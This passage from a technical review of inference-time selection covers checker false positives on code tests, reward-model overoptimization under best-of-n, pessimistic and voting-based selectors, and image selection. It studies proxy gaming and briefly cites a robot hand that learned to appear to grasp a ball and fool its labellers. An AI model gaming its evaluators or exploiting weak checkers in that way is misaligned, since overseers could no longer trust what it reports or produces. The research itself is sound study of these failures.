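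The ceiling also depends on p, so hard problems, where p is low, need an especially strict checker. If only 1% of candidates are right, there are 99 wrong candidates for every right one. A checker that accepts 90% of right candidates and 1% of wrong ones will then accept about 0.99 wrong candidates for every 0.9 right ones, so more than half of the candidates it accepts will be wrong.

### Weak tests and strong models

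Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each set comes with a small number of tests, and other researchers had written much larger suites for the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the larger suites to determine which programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each of several models, then counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite.

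Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Some models therefore could not catch up with GPT-4o however many attempts they made, because GPT-4o's first attempt was right more often than their passing programs were. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. If the researchers had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them, as many earlier studies did, every accepted program would have counted as right and the problem would not have shown up.

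Among ten false positives examined, most of the errors were logical mistakes or unhandled special cases. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers.

Iyengar examined the same data and found that wrong programs from strong models pass the tests more often than those from weak models. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues' result because the two studies define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues compare models by the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f in the formula above.

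A strong model's wrong programs can pass more often than a weak model's, even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all right programs pass, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A developer who replaces the generator therefore can't assume that the checker's old error rates still apply.

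### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Under the formula, the probability of success never falls as N grows, yet Stroebl and colleagues report that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because their scoring penalized mistakes. They gave one point for each right program, subtracted a fixed penalty for each wrong program that passed, and gave nothing when no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models compared, even with nothing subtracted for the attempts themselves.

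For a single problem with a penalty of c points, the expected score is the formula with tp replaced by tp − c·f(1 − p). The sign of this quantity does not depend on N, so more attempts always raise the expected score if it is positive, and even one attempt lowers the score if it is negative. The best number of attempts can be a small number, such as three or five, only for a mixture of problems.

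Suppose half the problems are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.01, and the checker again has t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. With a penalty of four points, the first attempt has an expected gain of 0.375 points on an easy problem and an expected loss of 0.19 on a hard one. By the third attempt, the generator has usually finished the easy problems, so the expected gain on them has dropped to 0.09 points, while the expected loss on the hard ones has only fallen to 0.17. Two attempts per problem is therefore best.

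Stroebl and colleagues found that the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and that the programs that eventually passed the tests on the remaining tasks were more often wrong. The effect was strong for Llama-3.1-70B but much weaker for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, and the researchers could not explain why. The best number of attempts also depends on the penalty for accepting a wrong program, which may be high for security software, where a hidden bug can let in an attacker, but low for a draft that somebody will read before using.

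### More tests and different tests

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) proposes improving the tests with a verifier that searches for valid inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs. Two programs may agree on every input in a benchmark's test suite but differ on one that the suite lacks. If each input has only one correct output, at least one of the programs must be wrong. The verifier can search for these inputs without knowing the correct output. In one case from the paper, a program passed the benchmark's entire test suite but failed on an input that the verifier generated.

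A disagreement between programs does not by itself show which one is right, and adding tests helps much less if the new tests miss the same errors as the old ones. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming tasks that contain a false premise, which can affect both the candidate programs and the model-written tests. For example, if a task wrongly stated that an input list is always sorted, a model might write tests with only sorted lists, and a program that fails on other lists would pass them all. With 64 candidates per task, using more than the basic five model-written tests only slightly reduced how often the checker chose a wrong program when a right one was available.

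In practice, the data-processing limit means that another hundred tests based on the same misreading of the task contain no evidence that the reading is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* similarly warns that if a developer copies the expected results from the program under test, the test will pass whatever the program does. It recommends working out at least some expected results by hand.

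### Choosing how strict to be

Many checkers produce a score, such as an estimated probability that a program is right, and accept every output that scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the checker's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The diagonal, where t equals f, corresponds to guessing.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analysed a rule that Dorner and colleagues had studied in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025): keep drawing until the checker accepts a candidate, then submit it. The success rate of this rule is the ceiling tp/s, and it takes 1/s draws on average. Rearranged, their result for the case with no limit on how far selection may shift the output distribution is

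ceiling = p + p(1 − p)(t − f)/s.

The second term is the gain over a random pick, which is zero on the diagonal and negative below it. For the checker in the example, the gain is 58 percentage points.

The difference t − f, a common summary of a checker's quality, doesn't determine which threshold is best. Suppose the example checker also has a stricter setting that accepts 50% of right candidates and 0.5% of wrong ones. The difference falls from 0.90 to about 0.50, but the ratio t/f rises from 19 to 100.

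| Draws | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 20 | 65% | 62% |
| 50 | 68% | 86% |
| No limit | 68% | 92% |

The strict setting rejects half of the correct candidates, which hurts when there are few of them, but it is clearly better with 50 draws. One point on the ROC curve is therefore not enough to predict how a checker will perform at every pool size. For very large pools, performance depends mainly on the bottom left of the curve, where the checker accepts almost nothing.

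Iyengar found this trade-off in real attempts at SWE-bench Verified by a 32-billion-parameter agent, with a language model as the checker. With only one attempt per problem, rejecting fixes whose estimated probability of being correct was below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a rejected fix. Iyengar's planning method, fitted to a sample of the problems, used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

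Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so it needs no threshold. As the pool grows very large, its success rate approaches the share of right answers among candidates with the top possible score. Suppose 60% of right candidates get that score. If only 0.1% of wrong candidates also get it, the ceiling in the example rises from 68% to 98.5%. If 5% of wrong candidates get it, which is every wrong candidate the checker accepts, the ceiling instead falls to 57%.

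Picking by score did better in some experiments and worse in others. On the SWE-bench attempts, keeping the highest-scoring fix beat every fixed threshold whenever there were at least two attempts. Iyengar also tested a score that combines many evaluators. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, picking by this score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking by the score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for using a single judge's verdict.

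### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer could spend the same budget on more candidates, a better generator, a second generator with different weaknesses, or more checking. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT, which estimates success rates and checker errors from a small set of labelled problems and uses the formula to choose among these options. On new problems, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

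One such rule was "always use the strongest model". On MATH, with a simulated checker, it scored about 12 points below the planner on average, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model. At those budgets, the planner drew three attempts from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. On CodeContests, with real tests, the planner beat this rule by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

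Mixing generators helped less than it would have if their failures were independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same MATH problems, and on 38 of the 128 problems each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Combining them produced a gain of 1.6 points, compared with the five points expected from independent failures. A second generator is most useful if it does well on the problems that the first one can't solve, even if it is weaker overall.

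Checking each answer more than once can help or make little difference, depending on the errors the checker makes. Iyengar collected repeated verdicts on each answer from a group of eight language-model judges and accepted the answer if most verdicts were favourable. Going from one verdict to nine raises the ceiling only if it increases t/f, the rate of accepting right answers divided by the rate of accepting wrong ones. On GPQA it did, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine verdicts therefore raised the acceptance rate slightly more for wrong answers than for right ones, and success barely changed.

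A budget also has to cover many problems. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examined the common practice of giving harder problems more attempts. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, the (k + 1)th attempt adds p(1 − p)^k to expected coverage, because it helps only if the first k attempts fail and it succeeds. An eleventh attempt adds 0.035 when p is 0.1, but only 0.0005 when p is 0.5, because the problem has almost certainly been solved already, and 0.001 when p is 0.001, because the attempt will almost certainly fail. The best plan concentrates on problems of intermediate difficulty and gives few or no attempts to those that are hopeless at the current budget.

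Bae used stored results from mathematics, programming and proof tasks to compare this optimum with rules that favour hard problems. When a model could solve most of the problems, the best published rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over equal division. On hard sets it achieved at most 13%, even when Bae supplied the true success rates.

With a checker, a developer can also stop working on a problem once an answer passes. It is then hard to know which unsolved problems are worth another attempt. When Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems as a guide, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without such information, no method did better than trying the unsolved problems in turn. The gain almost vanished if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, because most of the accepted answers on hard problems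 would then be wrong. Bae's evidence comes mostly from older open models, and it is uncertain how large these effects are for the strongest current models.

### Tasks without a checker

The coverage experiments show that generators can often produce right answers that they rarely give on a first attempt. This is probably also true of many tasks without a checker, such as legal advice or essays, but the user has no reliable way to find the good candidate. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of answers per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 83% to 98%, but the best of the voting and reward-model methods, which didn't use the answer key, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

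The accept-or-reject formula applies to any evaluator that gives verdicts, including a human reader, if it judges each candidate independently. Under this formula, selection quickly loses value as the checker weakens. If the generator is right 10% of the time and the checker accepts all right candidates, selection can raise accuracy to at most 31% when the checker rejects three-quarters of wrong candidates, and 18% when it rejects half.

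When the checker is this weak, improving the generator may be a better use of computation than drawing more candidates. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tried this on hard programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote simpler practice problems with reference programs, ran those programs to get the expected outputs, and trained on its own attempts to reproduce them. This required no checker for the original problem. When none of the methods compared had a checker, this one improved average accuracy by 35 percentage points, though it did not help when the model had almost no chance of solving the problem. It also depended on running code, which has no equivalent for an essay.

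Even for code, tests cover only part of what users want. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow conventions for names, comments and line length, and found that incorrect programs that passed the weak tests followed these conventions less well than correct programs did. Tests can cover almost none of what users want from an essay, so people have to grade a sample to estimate a checker's error rates. If those people wrongly approve 2% of bad essays, researchers can't use their grades to show that a checker's false positive rate is much below 2%. If a generator writes a good essay 1% of the time, a false positive rate of 2% would limit its success rate to about 34%, however many essays it wrote.

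## Experiments in which a learned reward model picks the answer

Test suites can't measure how good an essay is, so developers often select outputs with a reward model trained on people's choices. Drawing more candidates then improves the selected output up to a point, which depends on how much the reward model has learned, and can make it worse after that.

### Learning a score from comparisons

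To train a reward model, a developer collects comparisons. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(labeller chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

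If a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.2, the labeller should choose a 73% of the time. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose a and 1.31 if the labeller chose b. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

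The comparisons usually come from ordinary outputs, so the average loss hardly reflects the reward model's rare mistakes. These mistakes seldom matter in a small pool but often decide the winner in a large one, as with the grader's bug in the earlier example, because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

A rule that works on ordinary outputs can also fail on unusual ones. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Selection then favours answers much longer than any in that data, even though the extra length doesn't improve them.

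### Gold and proxy

Measuring this effect requires the true quality of thousands of selected outputs, which is expensive if people have to judge them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then selected outputs by proxy score and graded them by gold score. The models all came from the GPT-3 family and are now several generations old, but researchers still use the design.

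For best-of-n, this curve fitted the gold scores well:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

- R is the average gold score of the kept output, on a scale where unselected outputs average 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.
- d is the square root of the KL divergence, which the researchers calculated from n with the usual formula, ln n − (n−1)/n.
- α is the rate at which the gold score rises with d at the start.
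- β sets how quickly that rate falls.

The gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), where the derivative α − 2βd is zero. At d = α/β, selection is no better than a random pick, and beyond that it is worse. The table shows the curve for two hypothetical proxies, both with α = 1.

| Draws | Gold score with β = 0.2 | Gold score with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
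| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | −0.26 |

The better proxy peaks at about 1,400 draws and the worse one at about 43. The decline is slow because d grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Even the worse proxy still beats a random pick at 60,000 draws, although stopping at 43 would have given a much better result with far less computation.

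Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes the curve more convincing than one fitted afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to higher peak gold scores. A larger generator gained less from selection because its unselected outputs were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so a developer watching only the proxy score would have missed the decline. Regression to the mean can slow the rise in gold score, but it cannot reverse it when errors are normally distributed. The researchers attribute the reversal mainly to outputs unlike those the proxies were trained on.

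Training the generator by reinforcement learning against the same proxies produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had broadly similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A developer therefore can't expect the same KL limit to produce the same amount of overoptimization in both methods.

The number of comparisons used to train the proxy also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers found no simple formula for how the curve changes with the amount of data.

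### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for that formula with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A generator with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 comparisons (from two prompts) and 300,000 (from all 1,000).

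They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they found the number of draws that gave the highest average gold score and recorded the gain at that peak. Comparing the proxies at their peaks removes the effect of overoptimization.

The researchers repeated the experiment in ten settings with different proxies, labels and selection rules. Five settings used best-of-n, and the other five used a softer rule under which any response in the pool could be selected, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. In four settings the labels were noisy because they were sampled from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them.

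In all ten settings, the peak gain closely followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. R², the share of the variation in peak gain that the curve accounts for, was between 0.970 and 0.992 with clean labels and between 0.947 and 0.963 with noisy ones. With the smallest proxy, clean labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992. Curves that grew in proportion to √M or M fit much worse, with R² of 0.80 and 0.57 respectively.

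The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. In the same setting, a curve in plain ln M had an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxies slightly better than the square root did. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies with clean labels.

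Returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly. On the fitted curve, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 adds as much as going from 6,000 to about 85,000.

Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model of selection. Responses have independent, normally distributed gold scores with a standard deviation of σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the evaluator can pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws. If K is the limit on KL divergence in nats, the gain is therefore at most

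σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

If p is 1% and there are 10,000 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 3.26 standard deviations, a limit reached at about 550 draws. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit would be 3.90. More draws raise the limit only while K is the smaller quantity, after which raising it further requires more comparisons.

This model leaves out most of what a real reward model does, which is to generalize from the texts it has seen to new ones. The proxies in the experiment had never seen the test prompts, so they could not have picked out responses from their own training data. The good fit therefore supports the formula's shape more than the explanation for it. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. They found the peaks using gold scores on the test prompts, which a real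 user would not have.

Even so, the experiment shows that the extra gain came from what the proxies learned from their comparisons. The generator and the test pools were the same for every M, so proxies of the same size could differ in nothing else. We would expect this from the data-processing limit, since a choice can't contain more information about the target than the evidence behind it. Some of that evidence comes from the proxy's original language training, but repeated passes over the same comparisons did not help, which suggests that new labels are hard to replace.

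### The dispute over best-of-n

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n makes good use of a flawed reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward model has an average squared error of ε² on the generator's ordinary outputs. They compare the expected quality of the kept output with that of an output from a better reference model. Their result depends on C, the reference model's probability of producing an output divided by the generator's, averaged over the reference model's outputs. If the generator is right 10% of the time and the reference model gives only those right answers, in the same proportions, C is 10.

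For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n.

As the pool grows, C/n shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good output, while ε√n grows because the pool is also more likely to contain an output that the reward model overrates.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The reward model could then overrate one output in 100 by 0.1 and score the rest exactly. Most pools of 100 will contain an overrated output, and choosing it over a better one could lose up to 0.1. With the same ε, the reward model could instead overrate one output in 10,000 by the full range of 1. This rarely matters in a pool of 100 but can lead to a bad choice from most pools of 10,000. The losses of 0.1 and 1 match ε√n for 100 and 10,000 draws.

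Huang and colleagues prove that losses of about this size can occur. They also show that for any n, there are cases where best-of-n has a shortfall of about ε^(2/3), even when C is small. The best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, the two shortfalls are about 0.05 and 0.01, again leaving out constants.

Their alternative is a pessimistic method that limits how much a high score can raise an output's probability. It draws a pool of outputs, scores them, and gives each a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Here β controls how cautious the method is, and λ is the number that makes the weights average 1. The method then goes through candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns an extra random draw.

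For example, suppose a generator produces four outputs equally often, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.4, and the weights are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. With enough draws, the method returns the top-scoring output 62.5% of the time, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. Best-of-n would return the top-scoring output almost every time. If scores can't exceed 1, no weight in this example can exceed 3, however many candidates the method draws, so a rare mistake can become at most three times as common.

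With the right β, this method achieves the best possible dependence on ε, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. But the right β depends on C and ε, which users rarely know. In experiments on school mathematics with Phi-3-Mini and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the methods were within the margin of error, even though the researchers used the best β they found for each case.

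Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favourably. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They argue that text may not have a true numerical quality, because people usually judge it by comparison. They therefore measure success by how often the kept output ranks above a single draw in the true ordering.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
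|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected quality | Win rate against a single draw |
| Measure of the reward model's error | Average squared difference between score and quality | How often it misorders two ordinary outputs |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Can fall well short of the best method | Optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

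The conclusions differ because the earlier proof relies on rare outputs of exceptional quality. Suppose most outputs have a quality of 0, some have 0.1, and a very few have 1. A selector that returns a 0.1 instead of a 1 loses 0.9 in expected quality but almost nothing in win rate, because both outputs beat nearly any output drawn at random. Measured by win rate, the pessimistic method can do far worse than a simpler rule that Sriraman and Block propose.

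That rule picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the pool. At 2%, for example, it picks one of the top 20 out of 1,000 candidates, or one of the top 200 out of 10,000. No output becomes more than about 50 times as likely as in a single draw, so drawing more candidates no longer increases overoptimization. The user still has to choose the fraction, and the researchers expect plain best-of-n to remain more common where a decline at large n is not a concern.

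The better criterion depends on the task. Win rate is reasonable for a user choosing among drafts of a letter, but it counts a fatal error in medical advice as just one lost comparison. Neither theory gives much practical guidance on how many candidates to draw. If a reward model misorders 10% of ordinary pairs, the guarantee based on win rate already provides no useful bound at ten draws, though best-of-n may still work well. According to both papers, the number of candidates needs tuning, and a larger pool is not always safer.

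### Making one lucky score matter less

When the task has a short final answer, such as a number, several candidates often give the same answer. A selector can use this agreement to avoid depending on a single high score.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, start from the fact that best-of-n gives different answers when a user repeats it with new draws. On one mathematics question, the generator was right 30% of the time and best-of-n was right less than 80% of the time, even with large pools. But the right answer was still best-of-n's most likely result, so a user who could repeat it many times and take the most common answer would be right almost every time.

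Real repetition would be expensive, so Majority-of-the-Bests imitates it with a single pool:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Pick m candidates at random from the pool, allowing repeats, with m smaller than n.
3. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring candidate among those m.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, such as 10,000, and return the answer recorded most often.

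Suppose that in a pool of 16, the highest-scoring candidate gives the wrong answer 18, the next two both give the right answer 24, and the other 13 all give different answers. Best-of-n returns 18. With m = 4, the top candidate wins whenever it is among the four picks, which happens 1 − (15/16)^4, or 23%, of the time. The next two win 19% and 15% of the time. The answer 24 therefore has the largest total, 34%, and the method returns it.

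The value of m matters because the top candidate wins every subset that contains it. If m equals n, the top candidate is in about 63% of the subsets, so the method returns the best-of-n answer. Setting m to √n worked nearly as well as the best value in hindsight, and so did an automatic rule for finding a subset size at which the results are stable.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested Majority-of-the-Bests with five sets of questions, three generators and two reward models. It beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. On MATH500 with 128 draws, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points. Most of the largest gain was available without the reward model. In that combination, best-of-n was right 51.6% of the time, taking the most common answer in the pool was right 60.7% of the time, and Majority-of-the-Bests was right 62.9% of the time. In another combination, the same three figures were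 64.0%, 66.4% and 70.0%, so using both the scores and the agreement among answers had a clearer benefit.

The method does worse than best-of-n when the reward model is accurate but the generator is rarely right. Best-of-n needs only one right candidate with a high score, and that candidate will be missing from many small subsets. If the most likely result of best-of-n is a wrong answer, taking the most common result makes that error more consistent.

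Best-of-Majority combines the same two signals in a different order. It counts how often each answer appears in the pool, removes the answers that appear too rarely, and keeps the remaining candidate that the reward model scores highest. In the pool of 16, requiring at least two appearances leaves only 24.

An answer that the generator almost never gives therefore can't win because of one mistaken score. But the filter also removes right answers that are equally rare. If the generator gives the right answer 1% of the time, a pool of 64 contains it at least twice only about 13% of the time. On such problems, selection with a good reward model or a test suite would keep far more right answers. Methods that rely on repeated answers don't work directly for essays, since no two candidates are likely to be the same.

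### Picking images

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning in text-to-image generation. The test uses 398 prompts that ask for particular objects, colours, numbers or positions. The two models are the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. The main evaluator is a separate vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which answers one yes-or-no question about whether an image matches the prompt. In the table below, an image counts as correct if two other automatic judges both pass it. The shares in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

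| How the original model's image is chosen | Correct images | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 41.2% | 0% |
| Best of 16 by PickScore | 46.5% | 15% |
| Best of 16 by CLIPScore | 47.2% | 17% |
| Best of 16 by the vision-language model | 58.8% | 51% |
| Best of 16 by a perfect picker | 75.6% | 100% |

A single image from the further-trained model was correct 68.0% of the time. The original model matched this with about eight draws when a perfect picker chose among them, but still reached only 60.3% with 32 draws when the vision-language model chose. On prompts with familiar objects, the reward used in the reinforcement learning was a slightly worse picker than the vision-language model (43.2% compared with 46.0%). A reward can therefore be useful for training even if another evaluator is better at selection.

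The average combines two very different results. About a fifth of the prompts ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these prompts, people who looked through eight images from the original model found a correct one 52% of the time, while a single image from the further-trained model was correct 92% of the time. On the other prompts, people judged the best of 16 images, as picked by the vision-language model, to be about as good as one image from the further-trained model.

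Reinforcement learning also made some rare successes common. Given up to 128 attempts per prompt, the further-trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model did not. The original model solved half of these when given 1,024 attempts. Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much computing time per prompt as generating one image, so generating one image with the further-trained model instead would save enough time to offset each 1,000 hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

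### A second model as the truth

The image study also used models as judges, and compared with human judgments, each one's scores favored the method that used a similar model. People rated best-of-16 as 5.5 points behind one image from the further-trained model. On the same images, the gap was 10.8 points with a judge based on object detection, much like the reward used in the training. With a vision-language model as judge, like the picker, best-of-16 was half a point ahead.

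Labels from people explain much of the difference. The detection judge passed 90% of the further-trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images from best-of-16. The vision-language judge passed 35% of the wrong images from best-of-16 but only 19% of those from the further-trained model. The picker had already chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have faults that vision-language models overlook. A judge that is accurate on random images can therefore be unreliable on selected ones. Bhatnagar recommends that people check the selected images, although most images in the study had a label from only one person.

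Like an answer key that shares the evaluator's mistakes, a gold model can share the proxy's. If both overrate a confident tone, for example, the experiment will understate overoptimization. The experiment can also overstate it. If the gold model has a preference that neither people nor the proxy share, the gold score may fall while readers notice no decline.

Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. The shape of the curves is probably more reliable than the exact number of draws at which quality peaks.

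Human labels are imperfect too. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trained a robot hand by comparing videos of its attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to look as if it was holding the ball, and the labellers approved of those attempts.

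## Experiments in which the model votes on or judges its own answers

A developer who has no test suite, reward model or human labels can still select among sampled answers by using the model that generated them as the evaluator. The simplest method is to keep the most frequent answer. Others are to prompt the model to grade its answers, or to calculate the probability it assigns to each. These methods often beat a random pick, although they use no outside information about which answers are right. The gain must therefore come from information that the model already contains but doesn't reliably express in a single sample.

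### The most common answer

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, draws n candidates, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. In effect, each candidate's score is the number of candidates that agree with it. In the earlier pool of 24, 18, 24 and 12, the vote returns the correct answer, 24, although the reward model gave 18 the highest score.

As n grows, the share of candidates that give each answer approaches the generator's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the modal answer, which the generator gives most often. Voting accuracy on the problem then approaches 100% if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

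Suppose generator A gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Generator B is the same except that it gives the right answer 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 40%. The table shows how often a vote returns the right answer, with ties broken at random.

| Votes | Generator A (right answer 40%, top wrong answer 30%) | Generator B (right answer 30%, top wrong answer 40%) |
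|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 44% | 30% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% |
| 100 | about 88% | about 11% |
| 400 | about 99% | under 1% |

A random pick is right 40% of the time for A and 30% for B, whatever the number of votes. Voting greatly improves accuracy on A, even though most of its candidates are wrong, because the wrong answers differ from each other. For B, a large vote is much less accurate than a random pick. A vote of three or five is no worse than a random pick, because it rarely returns the two least common answers, which makes up for the times the right answer loses to the most common wrong one.

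Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem covers votes between two possible verdicts. If each juror is independently right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. With many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes.

The number of votes needed depends mostly on the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers. If those probabilities are p and q, the leader is on average two standard deviations ahead after about 4(p + q − (p − q)²)/(p − q)² votes. That is about 276 votes for probabilities of 40% and 30%, but about seven for 60% and 10%.

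### Where voting levels off

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, measured this limit on answers that other researchers had released. One log contains 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, all from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. Voting recovered about 30% of the gap between a random pick and an oracle pick.

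The generator gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. So more than half of the problems the vote got right were like generator A's, where most attempts failed but the wrong answers were scattered.

Voting improves accuracy less when the model is stronger. In the logs from Brown and colleagues' coverage experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 77% of GSM8K questions correctly with one attempt and 87% with voting. The 70-billion-parameter version went from 93% to 97%.

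The plateau came from the generator's tendency to produce some answers more often than others, not from dependence between attempts. If attempts made in the same session tended to repeat one another's mistakes, 256 attempts would be worth far fewer independent ones. Bay and Yearick checked for this by comparing each problem's success rate across the five sessions in the MATH-500 log. The rates varied little beyond ordinary sampling noise (the estimated correlation was 0.0007), so the attempts were practically independent, although Bay and Yearick call this the "dependent-draw" log.

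The preprint's title is more pessimistic than its data warrant. Adding votes does make a correct result less likely on a problem where the model's most common answer is wrong but it can also produce the right one. In the MATH-500 log, however, average accuracy levelled off.

Bay and Yearick also suggest drawing roughly as many candidates as the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. It equals 10 if a generator gives ten answers equally often, and its median in the log was about 13. The suggested number can be far too small when two answers are close. Generator A has only 3.3 effective answers, but its vote improves from 44% with 3 candidates to 88% with 100.

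### What ten thousand attempts are worth

The same preprint calculates that, for estimating a model's average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at each problem in a benchmark are worth only about two independent samples. This result doesn't limit how much selection can gain.

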